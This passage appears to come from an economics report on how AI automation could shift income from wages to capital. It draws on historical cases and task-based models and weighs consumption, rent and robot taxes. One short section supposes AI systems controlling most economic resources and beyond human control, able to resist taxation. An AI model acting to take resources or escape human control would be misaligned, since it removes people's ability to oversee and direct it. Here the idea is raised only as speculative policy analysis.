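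City people who had lost their jobs moved to farms, mainly in hilly areas with few machines. Farm residents in flat, mechanized areas were more likely to leave their county than those in hilly areas, but no more likely to leave farming. Many of those who left moved to poorer farms. Hilly counties didn't hire more farm labor, but families there grew more vegetables for their own use, so the newcomers seem to have come for food and shelter rather than wages. Tenants were more likely to leave than farmers who owned their homes, and landowners forced some tenants out.

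The hilly counties had gained no such advantage in earlier decades. In normal times, workers who left mechanized farms could go into more productive jobs, but in the early 1930s many went into less productive ones. Steckel and White's calculation would give a very different result for 1932 than for 1954. Boone and Wilse-Samson caution that flat and hilly land differed in more than tractor use. Farms on flat land were also larger and sold a larger share of their output, so falling prices may have hurt them more.

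### Telephone operators

The automation of telephone switching is a closer precedent for office work. In 1920 a caller usually spoke to an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almost all operators were young, white, American-born women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves.

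Feigenbaum and Gross (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024) used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to find out when each of nearly 3,000 cities converted to dial. By 1940, 332 had begun converting. Smaller cities usually converted all at once, and the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of employment for women of that age.

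Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to track operators who lost their jobs, because women changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that converted to mechanical switching with operators in cities that didn't, and with other working women of the same age and marital status who lived nearby. Ten years later, operators from the converted cities were less likely to be working, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while older women were especially likely to stop working. The overall effect was limited because many women of that period left work as they got older anyway, but operating a switchboard was one of the few jobs a woman could make a career of.

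Young women who reached working age after the conversion to automatic telephone switching were as likely to have jobs as young women elsewhere. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more worked in restaurants. Those aged 19 to 22 found jobs that paid about as well, while those aged 16 to 18 more often ended up in worse-paid ones.

It isn't obvious why the other jobs appeared. Dial telephones did little to raise productivity in the rest of the economy, and Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that lower wages led employers to hire more young women, though the wage data are thin. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that hadn't previously employed secretaries. They attribute the new jobs to employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The loss of operator jobs seems to have outweighed the new demand in cities that depended on manufacturing,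 or where the Depression had left employers with little reason to hire.

Individual cities switched to mechanical telephone exchanges suddenly, but the country as a whole did so slowly. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

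### Who got public help

The most successful public response was the expansion of high schools, which began before the tractor and had little to do with it. States and towns built the schools largely with property taxes, and the share of young people who graduated rose from about one in ten in 1910 to about half in 1940. This helped the generation that went on to fill the new office jobs, but it did little for a 45-year-old farmhand or a 35-year-old telephone operator.

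Farm policy mostly helped people who owned land. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the federal government paid farmers to plant less so that crop prices would rise. Landowners who planted less also needed fewer tenants and hired hands. Boone and Wilse-Samson cite research that found more people leaving the places where these payments were larger. The share of farms with a tractor rose from 17% to 32% during the 1930s, and Eisner cites work that links the faster adoption to the New Deal, which included the act. The act may therefore have sped up the displacement of tenants and hired hands.

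Social insurance arrived late and at first left out farm workers. The Social Security Act of 1935 created old-age pensions and a system of unemployment insurance but excluded farm labor and domestic service from both. These exclusions fell heavily on Black workers, who were also more likely than White workers to turn to farming when other work disappeared. In Boone and Wilse-Samson's sample, 18.7% of Black men who did not live on a farm in 1930 had moved to one by 1935, compared with 8.3% of White men. Congress brought regular farmhands into the pension system in 1951 and farmers in 1955. It extended unemployment insurance to farmhands only in 1978, and only on larger farms. The 1935 act covered telephone operators, but no state paid unemployment benefits until 1936, too late for operators who had lost their jobs in the 1920s.

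### Why leaving the farm could raise tax revenue

Most people who worked on farms didn't earn wages. Of the 12.1 million farm workers in 1910, 6 million were farmers and 3.3 million were relatives who worked on the family farm, usually without pay. The other 2.8 million, or 23%, were hired hands. Families also ate part of what they grew, and no government taxed that food.

A farmer's son who left unpaid work at home for a factory job at $1.65 an hour in 1954 would have earned about $3,300 a year. He and his employer would each have owed 2% in payroll tax, or $132 together, and if he was single he would have owed roughly $480 in income tax. His work on the farm had produced no payroll tax, and only his father's profit had been subject to income tax. Millions of moves like this enlarged the base for taxes on wages just as the federal government was coming to rely on those taxes.

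Many people joined that base without moving. In a separate history of the tractor, White describes millions who stayed in the countryside but worked off the farm. By 1954 almost half of all farm operators had a paying job elsewhere, and more than a million worked at that job over 200 days a year.

None of these researchers measured the effect on tax revenue, so its size is unknown. Payroll tax receipts also grew partly because Congress extended the tax to more occupations and raised the rate. The effect could also reverse, as when a laid-off factory worker moved to a hill farm in 1932 and grew food instead of earning taxable wages.

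A knowledge worker who loses a job today is in the opposite position, because the government already taxes the whole salary. In the earlier example, moving from a $150,000 job to a $100,000 one cut the tax on the worker's pay by 40%. The telephone operators are the better fiscal comparison, because they also earned wages already. A tax on wages would have lost revenue from the women who moved to worse jobs or stopped working, but little from the generation after them.

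### What the new jobs would have to be like

Displacement by AI would end as well as displacement from farms did only if employers created enough other jobs at about the time the old ones disappeared. Displaced workers would have to be able to do those jobs and reach them without moving far, since few farmhands moved. To protect tax revenue, the new jobs would also have to pay nearly as well as the old ones. This wasn't necessary for farmhands, who had paid almost no tax on their farm work.

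One reason for optimism is that young women's employment recovered after switchboard work was automated, one of the most abrupt automations on record, although nobody had planned the jobs that replaced it. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that many uses of AI will eliminate a single occupation of that size so suddenly. Demand may also protect more jobs than it did in farming. People buy only a little more food as their incomes rise (Steckel and White assume 2% more for a 10% rise), so better machines were bound to reduce the number of farmers. If legal advice or software became much cheaper, people might buy a lot more of it, and some of the lawyers and programmers would keep their jobs.

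Skeptics reply that a telephone switch could do only one job. The women who would have been operators became typists and secretaries instead, but those jobs are now among the most exposed because AI models can already draft documents and update records. Operators were also a small part of the workforce, whereas AI affects many occupations at once. The skeptics' bleakest comparison is between workers and horses. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910 and almost no use for them fifty years later, because they could do no other work more cheaply than a machine.

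People did better than horses because they could do many things that a tractor couldn't. The optimists are right about AI only if there is still a lot of work that AI can't do, and if spending is strong enough for employers to hire people to do it. In the 1930s, spending was too weak, even though there was still plenty of work that no machine could do. Even when both conditions held, many farmhands and operators who lost their jobs never fully recovered, so a government that relies on wage taxes could collect less from displaced workers for the rest of their careers.

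## Economic theory: who gains when tasks are automated

How well farmhands and telephone operators fared depended largely on what other work employers had for them. Economists study this question more generally by dividing production into tasks and asking which ones people do and which machines do.

### The task model

The standard version comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*. Making a shirt involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, sewing, keeping the accounts and selling the result. Imagine all such tasks in a row, with the ones where people have the biggest advantage over machines at the far end. Machines and software do every task up to a threshold, I, and people do the rest. The row has a length of 1 and runs from N − 1 to N. In the simplest case, where each task receives the same share of spending,

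labor share = N − I

New technology can change the demand for labor in three ways.

- Automation raises I. Machines do tasks that people used to do, and the labor share falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect.
- Automation also cuts costs, so the economy produces more, and employers need more of the work that people still do. This is the productivity effect.
- Firms invent new tasks that people do better than machines, such as designing databases. This raises N and the labor share, and is called the reinstatement effect.

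Total pay equals output multiplied by the labor share. Automation alone always lowers the labor share in this model, but total pay falls only if output grows too little to offset the decline.

### When wages rise and when they fall

Suppose production consists of 100 equally important tasks and people do 60 of them. Output is worth $100, of which workers receive $60. Firms then automate one more task, and the labor share drops to 59%. Workers as a group gain only if output rises above $101.70 (60/0.59). For a small change like this, with the amount of capital fixed,

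growth in output ≈ share of tasks automated × ln(cost by hand ÷ cost by machine)

A machine that halves the cost of the task adds 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.7%. That isn't enough.

| Case | Output | Total pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100.00 | $60.00 | 60% |
| Machine halves the cost, capital fixed | $100.70 | $59.40 | 59% |
| Machine cuts the cost by 90%, capital fixed | $102.30 | $60.40 | 59% |
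| Machine halves the cost, capital grows | $102.90 | $60.70 | 59% |
| Machine halves the cost, capital fixed, people get one new task | $100.70 or more | $60.40 or more | 60% |

The number of workers doesn't change, so the average wage rises and falls with total pay. With capital fixed, the average wage falls unless the machine does the task for less than about a fifth of what a worker costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are just good enough to replace people. An AI legal draft would also be so-so if a lawyer had to spend hours fixing it, but one that needed only a quick read could save most of the cost of an expensive task.

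Who gains from automation depends as much on capital growth as on the quality of the machine. When firms first automate a task, they have to draw capital away from other uses, so the return on capital rises. In the table's fourth case, investors respond by adding capital until the return falls back to its original level, and the saving from automation goes to wages. In practice, owners keep some of the gain as higher capital income, which *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) identifies as a source of rising inequality.

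Tax revenue follows the same pattern. At the earlier illustrative rates of 30% on labor income and 15% on capital income, revenue falls from 24% to 23.85% of output whenever the labor share falls to 59%. Dollar revenue stays at about $24 if the machine halves the cost and capital is fixed, and rises to about $24.50 if capital grows.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated these effects for the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labor by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35%. They inferred automation indirectly, counting an industry as automating if its labor share fell by more than changes in wages and capital costs could explain. A fall caused by growing monopoly power, for example, would therefore also count as automation.

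Nineteenth-century farming shows how labor can recover through growth in other industries. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labor's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. But the economy was shifting toward industry, where labor's share was already higher and rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

### What happens as automation nears completion

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends the task model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can do. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. If capital is fixed, wages rise at first as automation advances, then fall. Past a certain point, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, so some have to compete directly with machines, and that competition sets everyone's pay.

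Whether the economy passes that point depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century.
- If AI can do everything within 20 years, output grows much faster but wages collapse.
- If AI can do everything within five years, the same happens sooner.
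- If AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves many harder tasks, wages collapse and then recover once investment has caught up.

The last case most closely resembles rapid automation of office work. In that case, a government that relied on wage taxes would face a large but temporary loss of revenue, which it could cover by borrowing if lenders believed that wages would recover.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic result about wages under full automation. Computing power is costly, so a worker is still worth what it would cost to run an AI that does the same work. Total wages also can't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labor's share of income goes to zero as computing power expands.

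The two results conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo's guarantee holds if human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs, and the comparison starts from an economy with no computing power. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already use a lot of capital. To rent buildings and machinery, a zone without AI would have to match the price AI companies were willing to pay. Restrepo's argument then guarantees only that wages plus the income from the original capital won't fall, so workers who own none of that capital could still be worse off.

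Some work might stay human because people want it to. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after AI could do everything. Restrepo expects hospitality and live performance to survive too, but doesn't expect their pay to rise without limit, because customers would switch to AI once people became too expensive. A law requiring human judges would remove that limit on judges' pay, but customers' preference for human waiters probably wouldn't remove it for waiters.

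### Who gains under which conditions

Even if automation raises output by the same amount, the main winner depends on who faces competition and what is scarce.

- Customers gain most if AI vendors compete with each other and the firms that use AI do too.
- Firms that use AI gain most if they can buy it cheaply and have few rivals of their own, or if they adopt it before their rivals do.
- An AI company gains most if it has no close competitor. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that a monopolist would hold back sales to keep the price up. This would slow the fall in displaced workers' wages but make the economy as a whole poorer.
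- Owners of chips, data centers and robots gain if AI software is plentiful and hardware is scarce. Korinek and Suh expect very high returns on computing hardware to last only until investors have built enough of it, though this could take a long time. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the share of income going to physical capital, including this hardware, to approach 100% if AI can do all essential work. Both could be right, because an ordinary return on an enormous stock of hardware is still an enormous income.
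- Owners of land and minerals gain if growth runs up against something nobody can make more of. Korinek and Suh find that this also makes the outlook for wages worse.
- Workers gain if employers need their skills to build AI or to work alongside it.

These groups overlap. A software engineer with a pension fund might lose as a worker and gain a little as a shareholder and customer.

### Could capital receive nearly all income?

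Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would push inequality far beyond anything on record. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between 20% and 40%.

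If robots and AI could do all the work, new machines would no longer need workers to run them, so the return on capital wouldn't fall much as capital accumulated, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. People's incomes would then depend on how much they owned. The Gini coefficient for US income before redistribution is 0.42, and for wealth it is 0.75. If everyone's assets gained equally, income inequality would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher than 0.75, because less wealthy people hold much of their wealth in houses, which automation wouldn't make much more productive. And if the rich went on saving more and earning higher returns, inequality would keep growing. They think only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could prevent this.

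Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how the labor share could instead stay high even if machines did almost everything. They assume that tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor substitute for another. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a shrinking part of their income on each of them and more on the few things that still require human work. With β for the share of tasks automated and K/L for capital per worker,

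capital share ÷ labor share = (β ÷ (1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

where ρ is negative if tasks are complements. Automation raises the first term, and investment lowers the second. In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share approaches 100%, but capital's share of income levels off at around a third.

That result requires a lot of investment. Suppose ρ is −1 and automation goes from 90% of tasks to 99%. The first term becomes 121 times as large, so capital per worker must also grow 121-fold to keep the shares the same. This takes about 120 years if capital per worker grows by 4% a year, and about 26 years if it grows by 20%. If automation goes faster than that, capital's share rises. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it can approach 100% if automation is fast enough. They also call this simulation's assumption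 that automation is the only form of technical progress too extreme. Better machines would tend to lower capital's share, because they have the same effect as more capital.

Trammell and Patel accept that labor's share could hold up, or even rise, as long as some essential work still needs people. In Aghion and colleagues' model, labor gets almost nothing once machines do every task. So the disagreement is about whether AI will ever do the last essential tasks. Over the next few decades, the speed of automation probably matters more for public budgets than whether AI ever does those tasks.

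A high capital share leads to ever-growing inequality only under further assumptions. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, criticizes Trammell and Patel's argument for conflating several of them, including how fast equipment wears out, how much investment returns differ, and who really pays a tax. Wear matters because an owner who must replace machines every few years can't spend all the income from them. Differences in returns matter because one of the two forces behind the concentration would disappear if small savers could buy the same investments as billionaires. Trammell and Patel concede that AI might make it easier to pool small savings, but doubt that the gap in returns would close. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition for all income to go to capital owners, so that outcome isn't inevitable even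 in their model of near-complete automation.

### Inequality among workers

Earlier computers mostly replaced routine work and widened the pay gap between routine and more skilled jobs. AI could narrow some gaps if it replaces accountants and programmers sooner than electricians and nurses. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) assume, citing evidence, that more AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers. In their model, cognitive workers at some point start to consider manual jobs, and the best policy then switches from subsidizing AI to taxing it.

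A smaller gap between office and manual pay may not benefit manual workers. Former office workers who retrained as electricians, for example, would compete with existing electricians and hold down their pay.

Inequality could grow at the very top at the same time. Korinek and Suh describe a case where workers differ in how easily AI can replace them. In this case, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more, while most other workers become much less valuable to employers. A typical lawyer's pay might therefore fall toward a plumber's while a few lawyers become far richer.

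### Can the winners compensate the losers?

As with enclosure, the winners could in principle compensate the losers if total income rises. Jackson and Kanik calculate how large the transfer would have to be. Their model has three types of workers:

- Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders, do work that AI can also do. Their wage equals the price of AI, so it falls as AI becomes more productive.
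- Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build AI but also have uses elsewhere. Their pay rises faster than output because other employers have to compete with AI companies for them.
- Other workers, such as doctors and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it. Their pay rises in line with output.

To study taxes, Jackson and Kanik leave out the doctors and teachers, who don't need compensation. The table below shows a simple version of their model in which the two remaining groups are equally large and equally important in production, only complementary workers build AI, and both wages are 100 when AI first becomes worth using.

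| AI productivity | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Tax on complementary wages to keep substitutable workers at 100 | Tax to share the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 18.8% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.0% | 49.5% |

The tax needed to prevent losses rises until AI is four times as productive as at the start, and then falls. Early on, substitutable workers lose income quickly while complementary workers haven't yet gained much. Later, the substitutable wage has little further to fall, and taxable wages are much higher. At the peak, complementary workers pay 50 of their 200 in tax and still have 150, so both groups are at least as well off as before. The tax needed to share the gains equally keeps rising because the wage gap keeps widening. Both rates are higher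 if there are more substitutable workers for each complementary one.

The model makes compensation look easier than it would be. In it, everyone works the same amount however high the tax is, nobody moves abroad, and the government knows who belongs to which group. A 25% tax would also come on top of the taxes that already pay for public services. The model has no investors, so when AI vendors compete, all the gains go to workers. Jackson and Kanik suggest reading the tax as one on any scarce input to AI, including specialized hardware, energy and land.

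In this model, retraining raises the wage of a coder who becomes an AI engineer but does not help the coders who remain. More engineers make AI cheaper, which lowers the wages of engineers and remaining coders by the same proportion, so the relative gap between them stays the same.

If one company controls AI, the government can tax its profit as well. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, even a 100% tax on that profit can't cover displaced workers' losses until AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first used it. When AI is only slightly cheaper than people, the monopolist sells and earns little, but wages have already started to fall. A tax on AI profits alone could therefore raise too little early in the transition, and the government would also have to tax workers whose labor complements AI.

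### The numbers that the answers depend on

These models can show that higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher wages, and that a falling labor share doesn't necessarily mean wages are falling. But their predictions for an actual economy depend on quantities that economists know only roughly or not at all.

How easily firms can replace labor with capital is the best measured of the factors that help determine who gains from automation. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labor in the United States. But those studies cover the years up to 2017, before AI could write software or draft a contract. The saving from AI on a finished task is less certain, because the time people spend checking the work reduces it. The pace of investment depends on how quickly companies can build chip factories, data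 centers and power plants, and the price of AI depends on how many vendors stay in the market.

In Korinek and Suh's model, whether wages keep rising or collapse depends largely on how much human work AI cannot do, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. For a given amount of capital, wages depend only on how many tasks firms have automated so far. Two economies could therefore have identical wages for years before one of them ran out of human work, and no one could tell from their wage statistics which one it would be.

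## Economic theory: which taxes work when wages shrink

If wages shrink as a share of the economy, a government can try to replace the lost revenue by taxing profits, spending or machines. These taxes also affect how much people invest and how many workers employers replace. Existing taxes do too, and some economists think they already push employers toward automation.

### Do existing taxes favor machines?

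A tax system is neutral between labor and capital if it doesn't affect an employer's choice between a worker and a machine. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the US system of the 2010s was far from neutral, with an effective tax rate of 25.5% on labor and about 10% on software and equipment. The rate on software and equipment had fallen from about 20% in 2000, and the 2017 tax law cut it further, to about 5%.

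About half of the decline after 2000 came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. To see why the timing matters, suppose a company pays $1,000 for a machine that lasts one year, and investors require a 5% return. An ordinary machine brings in $1,050, just enough to be worth buying, while an exceptional one brings in $1,500. The table shows the corporate tax at a 21% rate, valued at the end of the year.

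| When the company deducts the $1,000 | Tax on the ordinary machine (gain of $50) | Tax on the exceptional machine (gain of $500) |
|---|---|---|
| When the machine wears out | $10.50 (21%) | $105.00 (21%) |
| On the day of purchase | $0 (0%) | $94.50 (18.9%) |
| On the day of purchase, after borrowing the $1,000 at 5% and deducting the interest | −$10.50 (−21%) | $84.00 (16.8%) |

An immediate write-off saves the company $210 in tax, so it puts up only $790. A year later it keeps 79% of the $1,050, or $829.50, which is 5% more than $790. The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost and taken 21% of the proceeds, so the machine is as attractive as it would be without the tax. If the company can also deduct the interest on a loan to buy the machine, the tax becomes a subsidy.

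The rate on the ordinary machine is a marginal rate, the tax rate on an investment that is barely worth making. It affects whether the company automates one more job. Revenue depends on the average rate, which is total tax divided by total profit. A very profitable company can pay 17% or 19% on average and nothing on the next machine, so very different tax rates for the same company can both be correct.

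Buildings get slower write-offs than equipment, so the shell of a data center is taxed at a higher rate than the chips inside it. CBO's 2014 estimates for capital were higher than those of Acemoglu and colleagues because CBO left out the temporary extra write-offs and used the official corporate rate, which many companies don't pay in full. The 25.5% rate on labor includes the entire payroll tax, although workers earn a pension by paying it.

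Taxing labor and capital at the same rate would still raise the cost of labor more, because the tax on labor applies to a worker's whole pay, while the tax on capital applies only to the return left after depreciation. On Acemoglu and colleagues' figures, $100 of software loses $23.40 of its value in a year and has to earn investors about $4.40, so it costs $27.80 a year to use before tax. A 10% tax on the return raises that to $28.30, and a 25.5% tax, the same rate as on labor, raises it to $29.30. Raising the rate from 10% to 25.5% would therefore make software only 3.6% more expensive to use. Acemoglu and colleagues' simulation assumes that all capital depreciates much more slowly, at 5.5% a year, so it probably overstates how much a higher capital tax would discourage the use of software.

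In that simulation, the best rates are 18.2% on labor and 26.7% on capital. Switching to them would raise employment by 4.0% and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points, but the welfare gain would equal only a 0.4% increase in consumption. The result depends on how much less people would save and invest if capital taxes rose. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital falls by 0.65% when investors' after-tax share of the return falls by 1%, based partly on evidence from wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia. Many theoretical models assume a far stronger response, which makes the best long-run tax on capital zero.

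Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a separate tax on automation, which would apply only to machines doing work that people are relatively good at. If other taxes stayed the same, the best rate would be about 10%. This tax would raise employment by 1.1%. It would reduce output by only 0.1%, because the jobs that stayed with people would be ones that machines do only slightly more cheaply.

Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* that a tax on AI would hurt the workers it is supposed to help. Another Cato Institute commentary (2026) notes that proposals as different as a robot tax and a tax on computing power rest on the same claim, that labor's share of income has declined and AI is speeding up the decline. Michel is right about machines that make workers more productive, because employers would buy fewer of them if they were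 taxed, and pay would suffer. Acemoglu and colleagues are concerned with machines that replace workers and save little money, but a tax on all AI would fall on both kinds.

### Taxing spending instead of wages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what a government should tax if AI eventually does almost all work. They separate the normal return on capital, which is the minimum investors require, from economic rent, which is any return above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing rent doesn't, because investors still earn the return they require.

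They first show how a falling labor share limits taxes on wages. If s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay,

maximum revenue from wage taxes ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + εs)

If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, and at most 18% when it is 20%. US governments at all levels collect about 25% of GDP, and no wage tax could raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29%. In practice, wage taxes would fall short at a much higher labor share, because reaching the maximum takes a tax rate of 77% even when the labor share is 60%.

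Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes instead. A 25% tax on all spending works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing savings, because $100 from either source buys $80 worth of goods. The tax doesn't discourage saving, since someone who spends $1,000 today gets $800 worth of goods, and someone who first invests it for a year at 5% gets $840 worth, which is 5% more. A 20% tax on investment returns would cut that gain to 4%. They roughly estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace all current US taxes.

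A flat tax on spending takes a larger share of income from poor households, who save less, than from rich ones. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this by paying everyone the same amount. If the payment were $10,000 and the tax 25%, a person who bought $30,000 of goods would pay $7,500 in tax and come out $2,500 ahead. A person who bought $200,000 of goods would pay $50,000, which is $40,000 more than they received. A billionaire who reinvested nearly everything would still pay little and would keep whatever influence the fortune brings.

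Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, also find that a consumption tax works best. They simulate a US economy in which machines that replace unskilled workers become 50% more productive, then change one tax at a time, with any extra revenue going to unskilled workers. The best consumption tax raises welfare by 9.2%, the best tax on unskilled wages by 0.3%, and the best tax on capital income by 0.01%. But the best consumption tax rate is 66.8%, which reduces output by a fifth, and they warn against taking that rate literally. The best rate was already 63% before the machines improved, so their case for a high consumption tax depends little on automation.

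Under Korinek and Lockwood's scheme, a household would pay tax on its AI subscription, but a law firm wouldn't pay tax on the AI it uses to draft contracts. The government would instead tax the firm's services when a household buys them. If the firm had to pay tax on AI, it might choose a more expensive way of doing the work, and the economy would produce less. A token tax, a levy on the units of text or data that AI models process, would therefore exempt businesses. Most of the AI that replaces knowledge workers is a business input, so such a tax would not slow the replacement.

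If consumption taxes were very high, people would evade them or do more for themselves. A tax on dishwashers, for example, encourages people to wash dishes by hand, because their free time is untaxed. Economists usually consider taxing goods at different rates more trouble than it is worth, but Korinek and Lockwood suggest it as a way to limit these responses. They would also accept some tax on the normal return to capital if consumption taxes reach their practical limit and wealth is still very unequal.

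The economist Matthew Weinzierl thinks these changes would be less dramatic than they sound. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) points out that most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax work much like a consumption tax for most households. He also doubts that the benefits of using many tax rates would justify the complexity.

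Weinzierl is more worried about people who lose their careers, and suspects that a large basic income would do little to help them adjust. The alternative would be to subsidize work, including work that people find meaningful but that pays little today. Korinek and Lockwood think payments should depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise, people are better off deciding for themselves whether to work.

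### Taxing economic rent

Land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, datasets that nobody can reproduce and companies with few competitors all earn rent. Governments have had little reason to separate rent from the normal return while capital received only about a third of income, but Korinek and Lockwood expect separating the two to become more worthwhile if capital's share grows.

Taxing only rent is hard because the profit on a risky investment can look like rent. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion trying to build a new kind of AI, and only one succeeds, earning $12 billion. The winner's profit is $11 billion, but the ten companies' combined profit is only $2 billion. If investors had expected the government to take most of the winner's profit, they wouldn't have funded any of the ten.

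A tax that also refunds losses avoids this problem. At a rate of 50%, the government would pay half the $10 billion in costs and take half the $12 billion in earnings, leaving investors with half the true gain. Immediate write-offs bring the corporate tax closer to this design. But a company that fails may never have a profit to deduct its costs from, and the interest deduction subsidizes borrowing.

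### Harvesting autonomous AI

In Korinek and Lockwood's second, more speculative stage, AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want to buy, control most of the economy's resources and reinvest what they earn. A tax on human spending would then miss most of the economy, and the government would have to tax capital directly, including its normal return. They compare taxing capital to harvesting a growing stock, since anything people take now can't grow further.

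In the simplest version, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on consumption next year relative to consumption this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. The tax applies to the whole stock of AI capital, including the year's growth, rather than just to profit. If $100 of AI capital grew to $120, people would receive $4.80 from the tax, nearly a quarter of the gain, leaving $115.20.

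The best tax rate is higher if people are less willing to go without now to have more later. In one variant, it is about 11%. People would take about $12.70 in the first year, but the stock would grow by only 7% a year, instead of 15% under the 4% tax. After about 14 years, the 4% tax would bring in more each year.

Weinzierl sees no great obstacle to taxing capital as long as people still control the AI. Most countries already tax dividends and profits, whatever the theory recommends, and Weinzierl argues that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. Weinzierl also asks why an AI that people no longer controlled would let them tax it.

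### Taxing the machines

Korinek and Lockwood generally advise against taxing robots or computing power used in business until AI systems take most resources for themselves. Other economists have found an exception when the government has no cheaper way to help workers harmed by automation.

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) studies a government that can see how much people earn but not how many hours they work or what they could earn. If it helps routine workers, who make $30,000 a year by working 1,500 hours at $20 an hour, a specialist who makes $100 an hour could earn $30,000 in 300 hours and get the same help. A tax on robots raises the pay of routine workers relative to specialists. Specialists then have less reason to cut their hours to get the help, so the government can be more generous to routine workers.

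In their simulation, the best robot tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. By then, everyone who chose a routine job before the machines improved has retired. Younger workers choose their careers knowing about the machines, and generous support for routine jobs would discourage them from learning other skills. A government might find it hard to let the tax expire, because some workers would always be too far into a routine career to change. The tax is not meant to replace lost revenue, since automation raises total tax revenue in the model.

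Growiec and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cognitive and manual workers and find the switch from subsidizing AI to taxing it that the previous section described. As long as cognitive workers earn more, AI narrows the pay gap and makes redistribution easier, so a subsidy helps. A tax becomes worthwhile once AI has pushed cognitive pay so low that manual workers are the ones who might cut their hours to qualify for help. They describe this as the point at which cognitive workers consider manual jobs, although nobody in their model can change type. They don't estimate a tax rate.

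Nakatani and Miyamoto find that the best robot tax is zero in their main simulation. The best rate rises to 1% if robots become three times as productive, and to nearly 10% if robots and unskilled workers are almost interchangeable. They compare only long-run outcomes, so their model leaves out the mid-career workers who justify the tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' simulation.

A 50-year-old accountant is in much the same position as those mid-career routine workers, so there is a reasonable case for a small, temporary tax on AI that replaces knowledge workers. These models don't support a large or permanent one. A more progressive wage tax could also redistribute income among workers, and *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) considers it alongside changes in capital taxes. But it has the same problem of well-paid people reducing their hours, and it raises less as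 wages shrink.

### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes a case for taxing automation that doesn't depend on wanting to redistribute income. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and some of that lost spending would have gone to other companies in the same industry. A company deciding whether to automate therefore counts all the wages it would save but only a fraction of the sales the industry would lose.

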